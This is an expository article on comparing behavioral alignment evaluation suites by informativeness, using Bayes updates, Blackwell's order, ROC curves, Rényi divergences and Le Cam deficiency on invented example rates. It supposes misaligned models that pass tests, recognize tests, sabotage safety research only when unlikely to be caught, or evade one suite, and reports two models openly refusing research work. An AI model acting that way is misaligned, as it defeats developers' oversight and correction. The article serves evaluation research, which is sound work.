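# Ranking behavioral evaluations by how informative they are about hidden misalignment

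## Evaluations as statistical experiments

A behavioral evaluation of an AI model is a finite procedure that presents inputs to the model and records only what it does. A suite is a fixed set of these evaluations and the rule for scoring them. Developers run suites on a new model before release, partly to learn whether it is misaligned, that is, whether it tends to pursue goals they did not intend. Misalignment can stay hidden because a model may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, so a suite's results are at best incomplete evidence about whether a model is misaligned. Statisticians compare sources of evidence using a theory called the comparison of experiments, which *Comparison of quantum binary experiments* (2011) credits to David Blackwell, who developed it around 1950. Lucien Le Cam later added a measure of how far one experiment falls short of another.

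### Why developers test, and what they cannot see

Several large developers have published policies that tie a model's release to its test results. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) quotes the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and treats each as a public commitment that maps evaluation scores to permission to deploy. The tables in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) give the rules of a dozen companies. Meta's rules, for instance, forbid releasing a model in the company's "high" risk tier.

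Most of these policies deal with capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, though Google's also covers misalignment. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes what a model can do from its propensities, the things it tends to do. A model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refrain. Testers can prove that a model has a capability by seeing it succeed once, but they can't prove that it lacks a propensity, however many times it refuses.

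*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of evidence about propensities. In 2025 and 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the users and supplied the tool outputs. Each job offered chances to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, human reviewers read a subset of those, and every flag they checked was a false alarm. The team found no sabotage, although two of the models often refused the work openly. It also warned that the test could miss a model with the propensity, because the model might sabotage only where it was very confident of not being caught, or wait for some other trigger.

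Developers have to reach a verdict from records like this one. In July 2026 Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 to be "very low", partly because it showed no new concerning properties compared with an earlier model that had received the same verdict.

A verdict of that sort is about the model's latent disposition, which is how it would act in all situations, including untested ones. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes this with alignment hypotheses, each of which specifies how likely the model is to take each action after every possible history of interaction. A test reaches only a finite set of those histories, so two hypotheses can agree on everything the test could record and disagree about the rest. This gap also occurs in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which researchers got past safety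 training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A clean record on the usual wording would have misled anyone who took it as a fact about the model in general.

### States, observations and experiments

The *state* is the unknown fact about the model that a decision depends on. Here it is either aligned or misaligned. The *observation* is the suite's scored result, such as a flag that is either raised or not. An *experiment* is a family of probability distributions over observations, one for each state. For example, a suite might raise a flag with probability 0.60 if the model is misaligned and 0.10 if it is aligned, and these two probabilities completely describe the experiment. The number of prompts in a suite and the ingenuity of its scenarios affect how informative it is only by changing these probabilities.

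Suppose each of three hypothetical evaluation suites either flags a model or does not. Suite A flags a misaligned model with probability 0.60 and an aligned one with probability 0.10. The respective probabilities are 0.35 and 0.01 for suite B, and 0.40 and 0.10 for suite C.

Judging how informative an evaluation is requires knowing how often it draws harmful output from safe models as well as unsafe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that draws harmful output from both kinds of model 90% of the time. Despite this high success rate, its results provide no evidence about which kind is being tested.

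How far apart the two distributions lie is their *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only one flag to look at, this is the gap between the two rates: 0.50 for suite A. The number has a practical meaning, which van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, derives for the two-state case. Suppose the states are equally likely beforehand and the tester only wants to guess the right one. Without evidence the guess is wrong half the time. The experiment lowers that error by half the total variation distance, so with suite A the tester is wrong a quarter of the time. (Van Rooyen builds the half into the definition, and the same suite would score 0.25 on that scale.)

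### One flag, one update

A *prior* is the probability of each state before the evidence comes in. Let it be 10% for misaligned, and picture 1,000 models for which that is the right figure, 100 of them misaligned and 900 aligned. Suite A flags 60 of the first group and 90 of the second. Of the 150 flagged models, 60 are misaligned, which is 40%. This is Bayes' rule:

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

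A flag from suite A raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 40%, but most flags are still false alarms. This is due to the low prior as much as to the suite. Of the 850 models that are not flagged, 40 are misaligned, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability to 4.7%.

| Suite | Chance of a flag if misaligned | Chance of a flag if aligned | Total variation distance | Probability of misalignment after a flag | After no flag |
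|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 40% | 4.7% |
| B | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 80% | 6.8% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 31% | 6.9% |

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of misalignment are 1 to 9. Suite A is six times as likely to flag a misaligned model as an aligned one. Multiplying the prior odds by this *likelihood ratio* of 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, which is again a probability of 40%. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44.

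When tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so many clean results together can be strong evidence. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that starts from even odds that its model is misaligned and runs 1,000 tests. The example assumes that a misaligned model has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving on each input. If the model never misbehaves in the tests, the odds of misalignment drop below 1 in 20,000. The paper calls this the naïve safety case because it treats the model's rate of misbehavior as fixed, and the rate would not be fixed in a model that recognizes tests.

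### Deploy or withhold

The developer can either deploy the model or withhold it. A *loss* measures how bad an action is in a given state. Deploying a misaligned model has loss D, withholding an aligned one has loss W, and the two correct choices have zero loss. A *decision rule* assigns an action to each observation, possibly with some randomness. One such rule is "deploy unless the suite raises a flag", and the company in the example by Kovařík and colleagues follows a rule of this form.

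Let p be the probability of misalignment given the evidence, D the loss from deploying a misaligned model, and W the loss from withholding an aligned one. The expected loss is p × D from deploying and (1 − p) × W from withholding, so deploying is better when p is below W/(D + W). Kaur arrives at the same rule, with the loss from an unnecessary delay in place of W.

Say that D is 10 and W is 1. The threshold is then 1/11, or 9.1%. With a prior of 10% and no test, the developer should withhold, at an expected cost of 0.90. With suite A it should deploy unless it sees a flag. The average cost has two parts, misaligned models that pass and aligned models that do not:

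0.10 × 0.40 × 10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49

No other rule based on suite A does better, so 0.49 is the suite's *Bayes risk*, the lowest expected loss any decision rule can reach given the prior and the experiment. Using the suite lowers the developer's expected loss by 0.41.

Real policies seldom state D and W. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies' frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The losses are also hard to set. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats handing decisions to an AI as a choice under uncertainty, and finds cases in which a capable but misaligned agent has a higher expected value than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach. A developer facing such a case would not want to withhold every misaligned model, and would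 need a different table of losses. Developers also have options between full release and withholding, such as release to a few authorized users. The two-action version omits these options but keeps the tradeoff that makes testing worthwhile, since a stricter rule withholds more aligned models as well as more misaligned ones.

### More informative, and informative enough

Suite A is more informative than suite C because it catches more misaligned models at the same false-alarm rate. A and B are harder to rank, because A misses fewer misaligned models but stops more aligned ones. Blackwell's order ranks one experiment above another only when the first is at least as good for every decision problem. This is the case exactly when the second experiment's results can be produced by garbling the first's, that is, by processing them without knowledge of the state.

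Even the best suite may not be informative enough for the decision at hand. If D is raised to 100 and W stays at 1, the threshold drops to about 1%. A clean result from suite A, the most reassuring result in the table, leaves the probability of misalignment at 4.7%, which is still above the threshold. The developer should therefore withhold the model whatever the result, and its expected loss is 0.90 with any of the three suites or with no test. Suite A is still better than C, but neither improves this developer's decision.

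More testing may help. Three clean runs of suite A would bring the probability just under the threshold if the runs were independent given the state. Kaur computes how much testing a given tolerance for risk requires when the two hypotheses are a certain rate of harmful output and half that rate. At even prior odds, with an unsafe deployment counted as a hundred times as bad as a delay, the requirement is 915 prompts with no harmful answers when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Enough prompts can meet those requirements, but repeating a suite would not help in the case Santos-Grueiro raises as a possibility, where the aligned and misaligned models produce the same distribution of results under that suite and the total variation distance is therefore zero.

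No published study appears to have ranked real alignment suites by Blackwell's order or Le Cam's measure. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes nearest, proposing to use the order to compare the internal representations of language models, but practical methods for doing so have yet to be developed. The results about suites A, B and C therefore come from applying general theorems to invented rates.

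### Why two states are a simplification

Dividing models into aligned and misaligned has precedents. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an economic model of delegation, has an AI that wants either to help its designer or to hurt them, and Kovařík and colleagues use a similar pair. The division also makes the mathematics much easier. *Comparison of quantum binary experiments* notes that, with two states, experiments can be compared solely by how well they serve in hypothesis tests. Plausible shortcuts fail when there are three states. In *Blackwell Boundaries*, Liu (2026) constructed two experiments on three states that meet a set of conditions economists had conjectured would make one dominate the other after enough repetitions, but dominance fails at every number of repetitions.

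Real models can be misaligned in many ways, and a single catch rate averages over them. Suppose half of all misaligned models are careless and half are careful, and suite A flags the careless ones with probability 0.95 and the careful ones with probability 0.25. The average is 0.60, as before. About 94% of the misaligned models that pass are careful, so a second run is much less likely to catch the models that passed than the first run was to catch a misaligned model. Three clean runs leave the probability of misalignment at 3.1% rather than 1%, and the developer with D at 100 should still withhold. The average also depends on the mix of models. If three quarters of misaligned models were careful, suite A would catch only about 43% of them with the same prompts.

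## Ranking evaluations by their value for every decision

Under Blackwell's order, one suite is better than another only if no decision-maker could prefer the other, whatever their prior, possible actions and losses. People who build a suite seldom know who will rely on it, and a developer and a regulator can use the same results but have very different losses. Because the ranking holds for all losses, it applies to both of them even if they never state theirs. However, it leaves many pairs of suites unranked.

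### Blackwell's theorem

When David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* appeared in 1951, there were two methods of comparing experiments. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman's method compared what decision-makers could achieve with each experiment, while Blackwell's examined whether one experiment could be used to imitate the other. Sherman and Stein showed that the methods agree when experiments have finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

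Take two experiments P and Q on the same states. By Blackwell's theorem, the following conditions are equivalent:

- Q is a garbling of P.
- For every set of actions and losses, any list of expected losses (one for each state) that a decision-maker can achieve with Q is also achievable with P.
- For every prior and every table of losses, P's Bayes risk is no higher than Q's.
- The posterior probabilities that P produces are a *mean-preserving spread* of those that Q produces. They have the same average, which is the prior, but lie further from it.

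A fifth version requires P to lower expected uncertainty at least as much as Q does under every concave measure of uncertainty. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* credits this version to Morris DeGroot. Shannon entropy is only one such measure, so a comparison on entropy alone does not establish the ranking.

It is easy to prove that a garbling can never be better. Write each experiment as a table with a row for each state and a column for each outcome, and write the garbling as a table M whose entry M(j, k) is the probability of reporting outcome k of Q after seeing outcome j of P. Then Q = PM. Suppose a developer has a rule for acting on Q's results. Someone who sees only P's result can draw a made-up result of Q with the probabilities in M and follow the same rule. In symbols, if the rule takes action a with probability δ(a | k) after outcome k, then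 in state i

Σₖ Q(i, k) δ(a | k) = Σⱼ P(i, j) [Σₖ M(j, k) δ(a | k)].

The expression in square brackets is a decision rule for P. In every state, it takes each action with the same probability as the original rule, so it has the same expected losses. The best rule for P is therefore at least as good as the original rule.

The converse is harder to prove because it requires a single garbling of P that works for all decision problems at once. If P is at least as good as Q in every problem, it follows only that each problem has some way of using P to match Q. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves that the single garbling exists by using a zero-sum game. One player chooses a rule for acting on Q, with losses between 0 and 1, and the other chooses a garbling of P. The first player's winnings are the rule's expected loss on the garbled P minus its expected loss on Q, added up over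 the states.

By assumption, the garbling player can keep the winnings at zero or below against any given rule. The game has an equilibrium because both players choose from bounded convex sets and the payoff is linear in each choice. At equilibrium, the garbling player has a single choice, M₀, that keeps the winnings at zero or below against every rule. If some outcome were more probable under PM₀ than under Q in some state, the first player could win by picking a rule that assigns a loss of 1 to that outcome in that state and 0 otherwise. M₀ rules this out, so no entry of PM₀ exceeds the matching entry of Q. Each row of both tables sums to 1, so the tables are equal, and Q is a garbling of P.

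### Imitating suite C with suite A

Suites A and C have the same false-alarm rate, 0.10, but A flags a misaligned model with probability 0.60 and C with only 0.40. To imitate C, someone who has A's result can report a flag with probability 0.64 if A raised one and 0.04 if it did not:

- misaligned: 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.40
- aligned: 0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.10

C is therefore a garbling of A, so no developer does better with C than with A, whatever their prior and losses. C's result can't be used to imitate A's, because matching A's two rates would require reporting a flag with probability 1.6 whenever C raises one.

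C can still be useful to a developer who has already run A. Börgers distinguishes being more informative than another experiment from making it redundant. An experiment is redundant if someone who knows the other's result gains nothing by learning its result. Redundancy depends on how the two results are related within each state. If C's flag were a scrambled copy of A's, adding it would be pointless. But if C uses fresh prompts, and its result is independent of A's given the state, the two suites together are better than A alone. For the developer with a 10% prior on misalignment who loses 10 by deploying a misaligned model and 1 by withholding an aligned one, running both lowers the expected loss from 0.49 to 0.41.

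### Scores and verdicts as garblings

Summarizing a test garbles it. The raw record of a suite is a set of transcripts, and an aggregate score is the same function of those transcripts whether the model is aligned or misaligned. A judge's verdict is also a garbling, even if the judge is erratic, as long as the judge's only evidence about the model is the transcript. The transcripts are therefore at least as good as the score or the verdict for every decision. This is a deduction from the theorem rather than a finding about real suites. The table of AI applications in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* has only one entry for this theorem under alignment, a forum post.

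A total score can lose much of the information in the individual item results. Suppose a suite has two items, and a misaligned model fails each one independently with probability 0.30. An aligned model fails the first item with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.20. At a prior of 10%, a model that fails only the first item is misaligned with probability 74%, and a model that fails only the second with probability 11%. A developer who learns only that the model failed one of the two items would estimate 18%. The total would lose no information if, for aligned and misaligned models alike, the items were independent and had the same failure rate.

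Forcing a judge to choose between pass and fail similarly loses information. QuantEcon gives an experiment with three outcomes, which have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. It then garbles the experiment by using a coin toss to replace the middle outcome with one of the other two, as a judge might do with unclear transcripts. The two remaining outcomes have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second. If the two states start out equally likely, the original experiment moves the probability of the first state to 86% or 14%, or leaves it at 50%. The garbled experiment moves it only to 75% or 25%.

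Blackwell's order compares records by how well a reader could decide from them if that reader could work out all the likelihoods without effort. A reviewer with ten thousand pages of transcripts and one afternoon may well decide better from a good summary. The argument also fails for a judge who has other information about the model, such as how developers trained it, because that judge's verdict can depend on the state in ways the transcript does not capture. The same could be true of an automated judge built from the model under test, since its verdicts might change with the state.

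### The test for two states

With two states, the order can be shown graphically using each suite's *ROC curve*, which gives the best detection rate the suite can reach at each false-alarm rate. Here, the detection rate is the share of misaligned models that the developer withholds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of aligned models it withholds. A developer with suite A can withhold nothing, withhold the flagged models or withhold everything, which gives three points on the curve. Choosing between these policies at random gives the straight lines that join these points.

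One experiment dominates another exactly when, for every test that uses the other, it offers a test with error rates that are no higher for either kind of error, as Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) explain in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. In terms of curves, a suite dominates when its ROC curve is nowhere below the other's. A real suite's curve would have to come from data. (Suite B flags misaligned models with probability 0.35 and aligned ones with probability 0.01.)

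| False-alarm rate | Detection with A | Detection with B | Detection with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 30% | 38% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% | 41% | 40% |
| 20% | 64% | 47% | 47% |

The curves for A and B cross at a false-alarm rate of about 6.4%. B detects more below that rate and A detects more above it, so neither dominates. B does dominate C, even though C flags more misaligned models. A developer using B can also withhold a random 9% of the models that B doesn't flag. This raises the false-alarm rate to C's 10% and the detection rate to 41%, just above C's 40%.

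The crossing matters once someone assigns losses to errors. The next table gives the lowest expected loss for a developer who has a 10% prior and loses 1 by withholding an aligned model.

| Loss from deploying a misaligned model | A | B | C | No test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.139 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.334 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.659 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

A is better for developers who assign a larger loss to a bad deployment, because it misses fewer misaligned models. When that loss is 2, B is better because false alarms make up more of the total expected loss. A and B have the same expected loss when a bad deployment has a loss of 3.24. C never has the lowest expected loss. At a loss of 2, it is no better than no test, because even when C flags a model, the probability of misalignment is too low to justify withholding it.

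With two states, checking every possible decision reduces to a few comparisons. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) proves that it is enough to check decisions with two actions, each of which is described by one threshold. In the deployment problem, the threshold is the probability of misalignment at which the developer is indifferent between deploying and withholding. The comparison is necessary only at thresholds equal to the posteriors that the supposedly better suite can produce.

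Those posteriors are 4.7% and 40% for A. A threshold of 40% corresponds to a loss of 1.5 from deploying a misaligned model. At that threshold, the expected loss is 0.15 with A and 0.107 with B, so A does not dominate B. One of B's posteriors is 6.8%, and a threshold of 6.8% corresponds to a loss of about 13.7 from deploying a misaligned model. At that threshold, the expected loss is 0.64 with A and 0.90 with B, so B does not dominate A.

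A more detailed report could remove the need to choose between A and B. Suppose both flags come from the same numerical score, and B's flag has a higher bar. The report could then place each model above both bars, between them or below both. These levels would have probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 for a misaligned model, and 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 for an aligned one. Anyone with this report can reconstruct either flag, so it dominates both A and B. Its expected cost is 0.139 at a loss of 2 and 0.29 at a loss of 5, the same as the better suite's in each case.

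### Adding a state that one suite cannot detect

These rankings treat all misaligned models alike. Suppose there is a third state, "evasive", in which the model is misaligned but behaves well on every item of suite A. Suite A flags an evasive model with probability 0.10, the same as an aligned one. Suppose also that C's prompts differ enough from A's that C flags evasive models as often as other misaligned models, with probability 0.40.

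C is no longer a garbling of A. C's results separate aligned models from evasive ones, but A's results have the same distribution for both, so no processing of A's results can separate them. A is not a garbling of C either, because A's results can distinguish evasive models from openly misaligned ones and C's cannot.

The better choice now depends on how common evasive models are. For the developer who loses 10 by deploying a misaligned model, with the total probability of misalignment still at 10%, the expected loss is 0.54 with A and 0.69 with C if a tenth of misaligned models are evasive. If half are evasive, the expected loss rises to 0.74 with A and stays at 0.69 with C. The two suites have equal expected losses when the share is 40%, but the developer may have no good way to estimate the actual share.

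A suite that cannot distinguish two states cannot dominate any suite that can, however well it distinguishes other states. Adding states can remove a ranking between two suites but cannot create one, because the same garbling must reproduce the lower-ranked suite's results in every state.

Some rankings hold no matter how many states are added. A score, for example, remains a garbling of the transcripts however many ways a model can be misaligned. Liu also proves that if two yes-or-no audits observe the same behavior, and each gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate below one half that does not depend on the state, the noisier audit is a garbling of the other. For example, suppose two judges look for the same act of sabotage, one with an error rate of 5% and the other 20%. Reversing the better judge's verdicts at random with probability one in six gives them exactly the worse judge's error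 rate.

### Gaps in the order

Blackwell's order is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of experiments unranked. With two states, it is also a *lattice*, meaning that any two experiments have a least upper bound (the weakest experiment that dominates both) and a greatest lower bound (the strongest experiment that both dominate). The least upper bound of A and B is the three-level report. Their greatest lower bound is a suite with a single flag, whose detection rate (about 39%) and false-alarm rate (about 6.4%) are those at which the two ROC curves cross.

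This structure does not hold with three or more states, as Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) show in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*. They consider a decision-maker who uses an experiment's result to choose between two actions. Each decision rule gives a probability of taking the first action in each state, and their proof uses the set of all such combinations of probabilities. With two states, this set is the area between the ROC curve and its mirror image. With three, it is a solid called a zonotope, whose faces must all have a certain symmetry. They construct two experiments whose solids overlap in a shape with triangular faces. Triangles lack the required symmetry, so no single experiment could produce this shape, and the two experiments therefore have no greatest lower bound. Similarly, there may be no weakest suite that meets several requirements.

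Critics complain more often that the order ranks too few pairs. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, repeats Jewitt's earlier objections that the order doesn't rank some pairs in which one experiment seems obviously better, and that it can be computationally intractable to check. Chen builds on an example from Bertschinger and Rauh, which translates easily to model testing.

Suppose a model has one of three faults, each equally likely, and the developer must choose one of three deployments. Each deployment is safe unless the model has the matching fault. The first suite identifies the fault 99% of the time and reports nothing otherwise. The second never identifies the fault, but always rules out one of the two the model does not have. The first suite is far better for identifying the fault, but only the second always lets the developer choose a safe deployment. The first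 leaves the developer guessing 1% of the time, which leads to harm in one case out of 300. Blackwell's order therefore does not rank the two suites, and it still would not if the first suite failed only once in a million runs.

Chen proposes a weaker order that does rank them. A likelihood ratio is an outcome's probability in one state divided by its probability in a chosen reference state, so with three states each outcome has two ratios. Blackwell's order requires the better experiment to have a higher average for every convex function of the two ratios together. The *linear convex order* considers only weighted sums of the ratios, one sum at a time, and requires each sum to be more spread out under the better experiment. This requirement is weaker than Blackwell's when there are three or more states and equivalent to it when there are two.

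Chen proves that one experiment is higher in this weaker order exactly when it is at least as good for every decision between two actions. Another version of this condition is easier to check. Sorting the states into two groups and assigning weights within each group turns the problem into one with two states. The higher experiment must be at least as good for every such grouping and weighting, and each comparison needs only a pair of ROC curves. In the example with three faults, the first suite is higher in this order as long as it identifies the fault at least half the time.

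This order is the one that matters for a developer who can only deploy or withhold, since the example depends on having three actions. Chen extends the result to some larger sets of actions. It holds if the actions can be arranged in a sequence so that, whatever the decision-maker believes, expected payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. This would often be true of the choice between withholding a model, releasing it to a few authorized users and releasing it to everyone, but not of a choice among three patches for unrelated faults.

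The weaker order does not rank suites A and C once evasive models are possible, because even a developer with only two actions, deploy or withhold, prefers A or C depending on the share of evasive models. Bertschinger and Rauh give a more general reason. If an experiment has only two outcomes and is no better than another for any two-action decision, then it is no better for any decision at all. The weaker order can therefore add rankings only when the lower-ranked suite reports more than a single flag.

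### Repeated tests

Developers can run a suite many times, and repeated runs of two suites can be ranked even when single runs cannot. If one experiment dominates another, then n independent runs of the first dominate n independent runs of the second. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether n runs of one experiment can dominate n runs of another when neither experiment dominates in a single run. They can, and Mu and colleagues discuss a family of examples due to Azrieli.

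In one of these, the first test reveals the state half the time and otherwise reports nothing. The second test always gives an answer, but it is wrong 10% of the time. If the two states are equally likely and the aim is to guess the right one, the chance of error after one run is 25% with the first test and 10% with the second. But the first test's chance of error halves with every run. After ten runs of each, it is about 0.05% for the first test and 0.09% for the second, and with enough runs the first test is better for every decision.

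For experiments on two states, Mu and colleagues found a general criterion. It uses the *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how different two distributions p and q are. For each positive number t other than 1, the divergence is

Rₜ = (1 / (t − 1)) × log Σₓ p(x)ᵗ q(x)¹⁻ᵗ,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. At t = 1, the limit of this formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As t grows, the measure depends more and more on the outcomes that favor p most strongly, and in the limit it is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Divergences add up over independent runs, so repetition cannot reverse a comparison between two of them.

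The theorem covers pairs of experiments that have bounded likelihood ratios and differ in both their largest and smallest ratios. One experiment dominates the other for all sufficiently large numbers of runs if and only if it has the higher Rényi divergence at every t, whichever of the two states p comes from. Dominance may still hold at one small number of runs and fail at a larger one. In another example from the paper, two runs of one experiment dominate two runs of the other, but three runs of the first do not dominate three runs of the other.

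By this criterion, neither suite A nor suite B ranks above the other when both are run the same number of times, however large that number is. B's strongest evidence of misalignment from one run has a likelihood ratio of 35, compared with 6 for A. A clean result is stronger evidence of alignment from A, with a ratio of 2.25, than from B, with a ratio of 1.52. These gaps widen with every run. For any number of runs, some developer who withholds a model only on overwhelming evidence of misalignment will prefer B, and some developer who deploys a model only on overwhelming evidence of alignment will prefer A.

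Two runs of either suite dominate one run of the other. Two independent runs of A both raise a flag with probability 0.36 for a misaligned model and 0.01 for an aligned one, which is slightly better than a single run of B. Two runs of B can detect 61% of misaligned models at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is slightly better than a single run of A. If one suite costs less than half as much to run as the other, every developer should therefore prefer to run it twice. Mu and colleagues prove that for any two informative experiments on two states with bounded likelihood ratios, enough runs of either one dominate a single run of the other. The runs must be independent given whether the model is misaligned, which is unlikely if some misaligned models are more careful than others.

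For three or more states, Mu and colleagues proposed a longer list of conditions. They showed that large-sample dominance requires these conditions and conjectured that the conditions also guarantee it. The counterexample that Liu published in September 2026 consists of two experiments, P and Q, with two outcomes each:

| State | P, first outcome | P, second outcome | Q, first outcome | Q, second outcome |
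|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

P meets every condition on the list for dominating Q, including a higher Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of states. However, one decision shows that a single run of P does not dominate a single run of Q. Suppose the three states are equally likely and the choice is between continuing, which yields 2 in state 0 and nothing otherwise, and auditing, which yields 1 in states 1 and 2 and nothing in state 0. The best expected payoff is 2/3 with P and 32/45, or about 0.71, with Q. P does worse because its two outcomes are equally likely both in state 0 and in an even mixture of states 1 and 2, so its result doesn't help with this choice.

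To cover any number of runs, Liu uses likelihood ratios relative to state 0. P's first outcome has ratios of 0.4 for state 1 and 1.6 for state 2, and its second outcome has the same ratios swapped, so the product is 0.64 for both. Q's second outcome has ratios of 6/5 and 8/15, and their product is also 0.64. If Q were a garbling of P, the ratios for this outcome would be weighted averages of the ratios for P's outcomes. Averaging two different pairs with the same product always gives a pair with a larger product, so P would need an outcome with exactly the ratios 6/5 and 8/15, but it has none.

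After n runs, every outcome of P has a product of 0.64ⁿ, and so does the outcome in which all n runs of Q give the second result. A match would require a whole number m with 4ᵐ = 3ⁿ, which is impossible because 4ᵐ is a power of 2 and 3ⁿ is a power of 3.

The proof depends on the products being exactly equal. It disproves the conjecture as a claim about all finite experiments, but a criterion that excluded such coincidences could still be correct. Liu also proves that the proposed conditions are sufficient in some restricted settings. In one, the state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of several modules is faulty. Each fact has its own test, and the test results are independent of each other given the state.

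## Measuring how far one evaluation falls short of another

Blackwell's order doesn't rank suites A and B, and it doesn't measure how much a developer would lose by using one in place of the other. Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of that loss in 1964. It is the smallest error someone could achieve when using one experiment's result to imitate the other experiment.

The two unranked suites both look for one of three faults. The first identifies the fault 99% of the time, while the second always rules out one of the three. On Le Cam's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the first suite falls short of the second by 1/300, and the second falls short of the first by 0.495. If the first suite failed only once in a million runs, its shortfall would drop to one in three million.

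### Deficiency and the Le Cam distance

Let P be the experiment the developer has and Q the one it would like to have, each written as a table with a row for each state. Garbling P's result with a table M gives an imitation of Q whose probabilities are PM. In each state, the error of the imitation is its total variation distance from Q. The *deficiency* of P relative to Q is the worst of these errors under the best possible garbling:

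δ(P, Q) = min over M of [ max over states i of TV((PM)ᵢ, Qᵢ) ]

Textbooks write an infimum instead of the minimum because there might be no best garbling when there are infinitely many outcomes. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, proves that a best garbling always exists when there are finitely many states.

In the best garbling of the first fault-finding suite, the imitator responds to a named fault by ruling out one of the other two at random, exactly as the second suite would. If the suite reports nothing, the imitator rules out one of the three at random and is wrong a third of the time. The suite reports nothing in 1% of cases, so the imitator is wrong in 1/300 of cases overall.

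The deficiency of one experiment relative to another can be very different from the deficiency of the second relative to the first. The *Le Cam distance* between them is the larger of the two. A developer who replaces one suite with a second, and later replaces the second with a third, loses at most the sum of the deficiencies from the two replacements.

Sources differ by a factor of two in how they scale deficiency. The numbers here use Wang's convention, in which total variation and losses both range from 0 to 1. Torgersen's *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection* and Helgeland's *Additional Observations and Statistical Information in the Case of 1-Parameter Exponential Distributions* (1979) measure total variation from 0 to 2 and allow losses between −1 and 1, which doubles every deficiency.

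### The risk guarantee

Suppose P's deficiency relative to Q is ε and all losses lie between 0 and 1. Then for every rule for acting on Q's result, there is a rule for acting on P's result whose expected loss is at most ε higher in every state.

To prove this, suppose the developer garbles P's result into an imitation of Q's and applies the original rule to the imitation. In each state, the imitation differs from Q by at most ε in total variation. Further processing cannot increase total variation distance, so the distribution of the developer's actions is also within ε of what it would be with Q. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, its expected value differs by at most ε as well.

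The converse also holds. If using P instead of Q raises the expected loss by at most ε in every decision problem with losses between 0 and 1, then a single garbling of P reproduces Q to within ε in every state. Statisticians call the two directions together the *randomization criterion*. Van Rooyen proves a version of it for a fixed prior by letting the decision-maker's actions be the possible results of Q. A rule for acting on P is then a garbling of P whose output is a guess at Q's result. A game like the one in Börgers's proof of Blackwell's theorem then gives one garbling that works for all losses. Wang shows that the largest advantage of Q over P, across all priors and all payoffs between 0 and 1, is exactly δ(P, Q).

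When ε is zero, the imitation is perfect in every state, so Q is a garbling of P. The criterion then becomes Blackwell's theorem.

### Calculating the deficiency of A and B

With finitely many states and outcomes, finding the best garbling is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves. Its unknowns are the entries of M, the error ε, and a number u(i, k) for each state i and outcome k, which records how far the imitation's probability falls below Q's. The program minimizes ε subject to

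- M(j, k) ≥ 0, and Σₖ M(j, k) = 1 for each outcome j of P
- u(i, k) ≥ 0, and u(i, k) ≥ Q(i, k) − Σⱼ P(i, j) M(j, k)
- Σₖ u(i, k) ≤ ε for each state i.

Adding up the shortfalls is enough. Both distributions sum to 1, so the excesses add up to the same total, which is the total variation distance.

For two suites with one flag each, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Suite A's detection and false-alarm rates are 0.60 and 0.10, and those of the target, suite B, are 0.35 and 0.01. Someone imitating B should never report a flag when A is clean, because that would add more false alarms than detections. If A does raise a flag, let them report it with probability x. The imitation then has a detection rate of 0.60x, which should be 0.35, and a false-alarm rate of 0.10x, which should be 0.01. The worse of the two errors is smallest when they are equal:

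0.35 − 0.60x = 0.10x − 0.01, so x = 0.514 and the error is 0.041.

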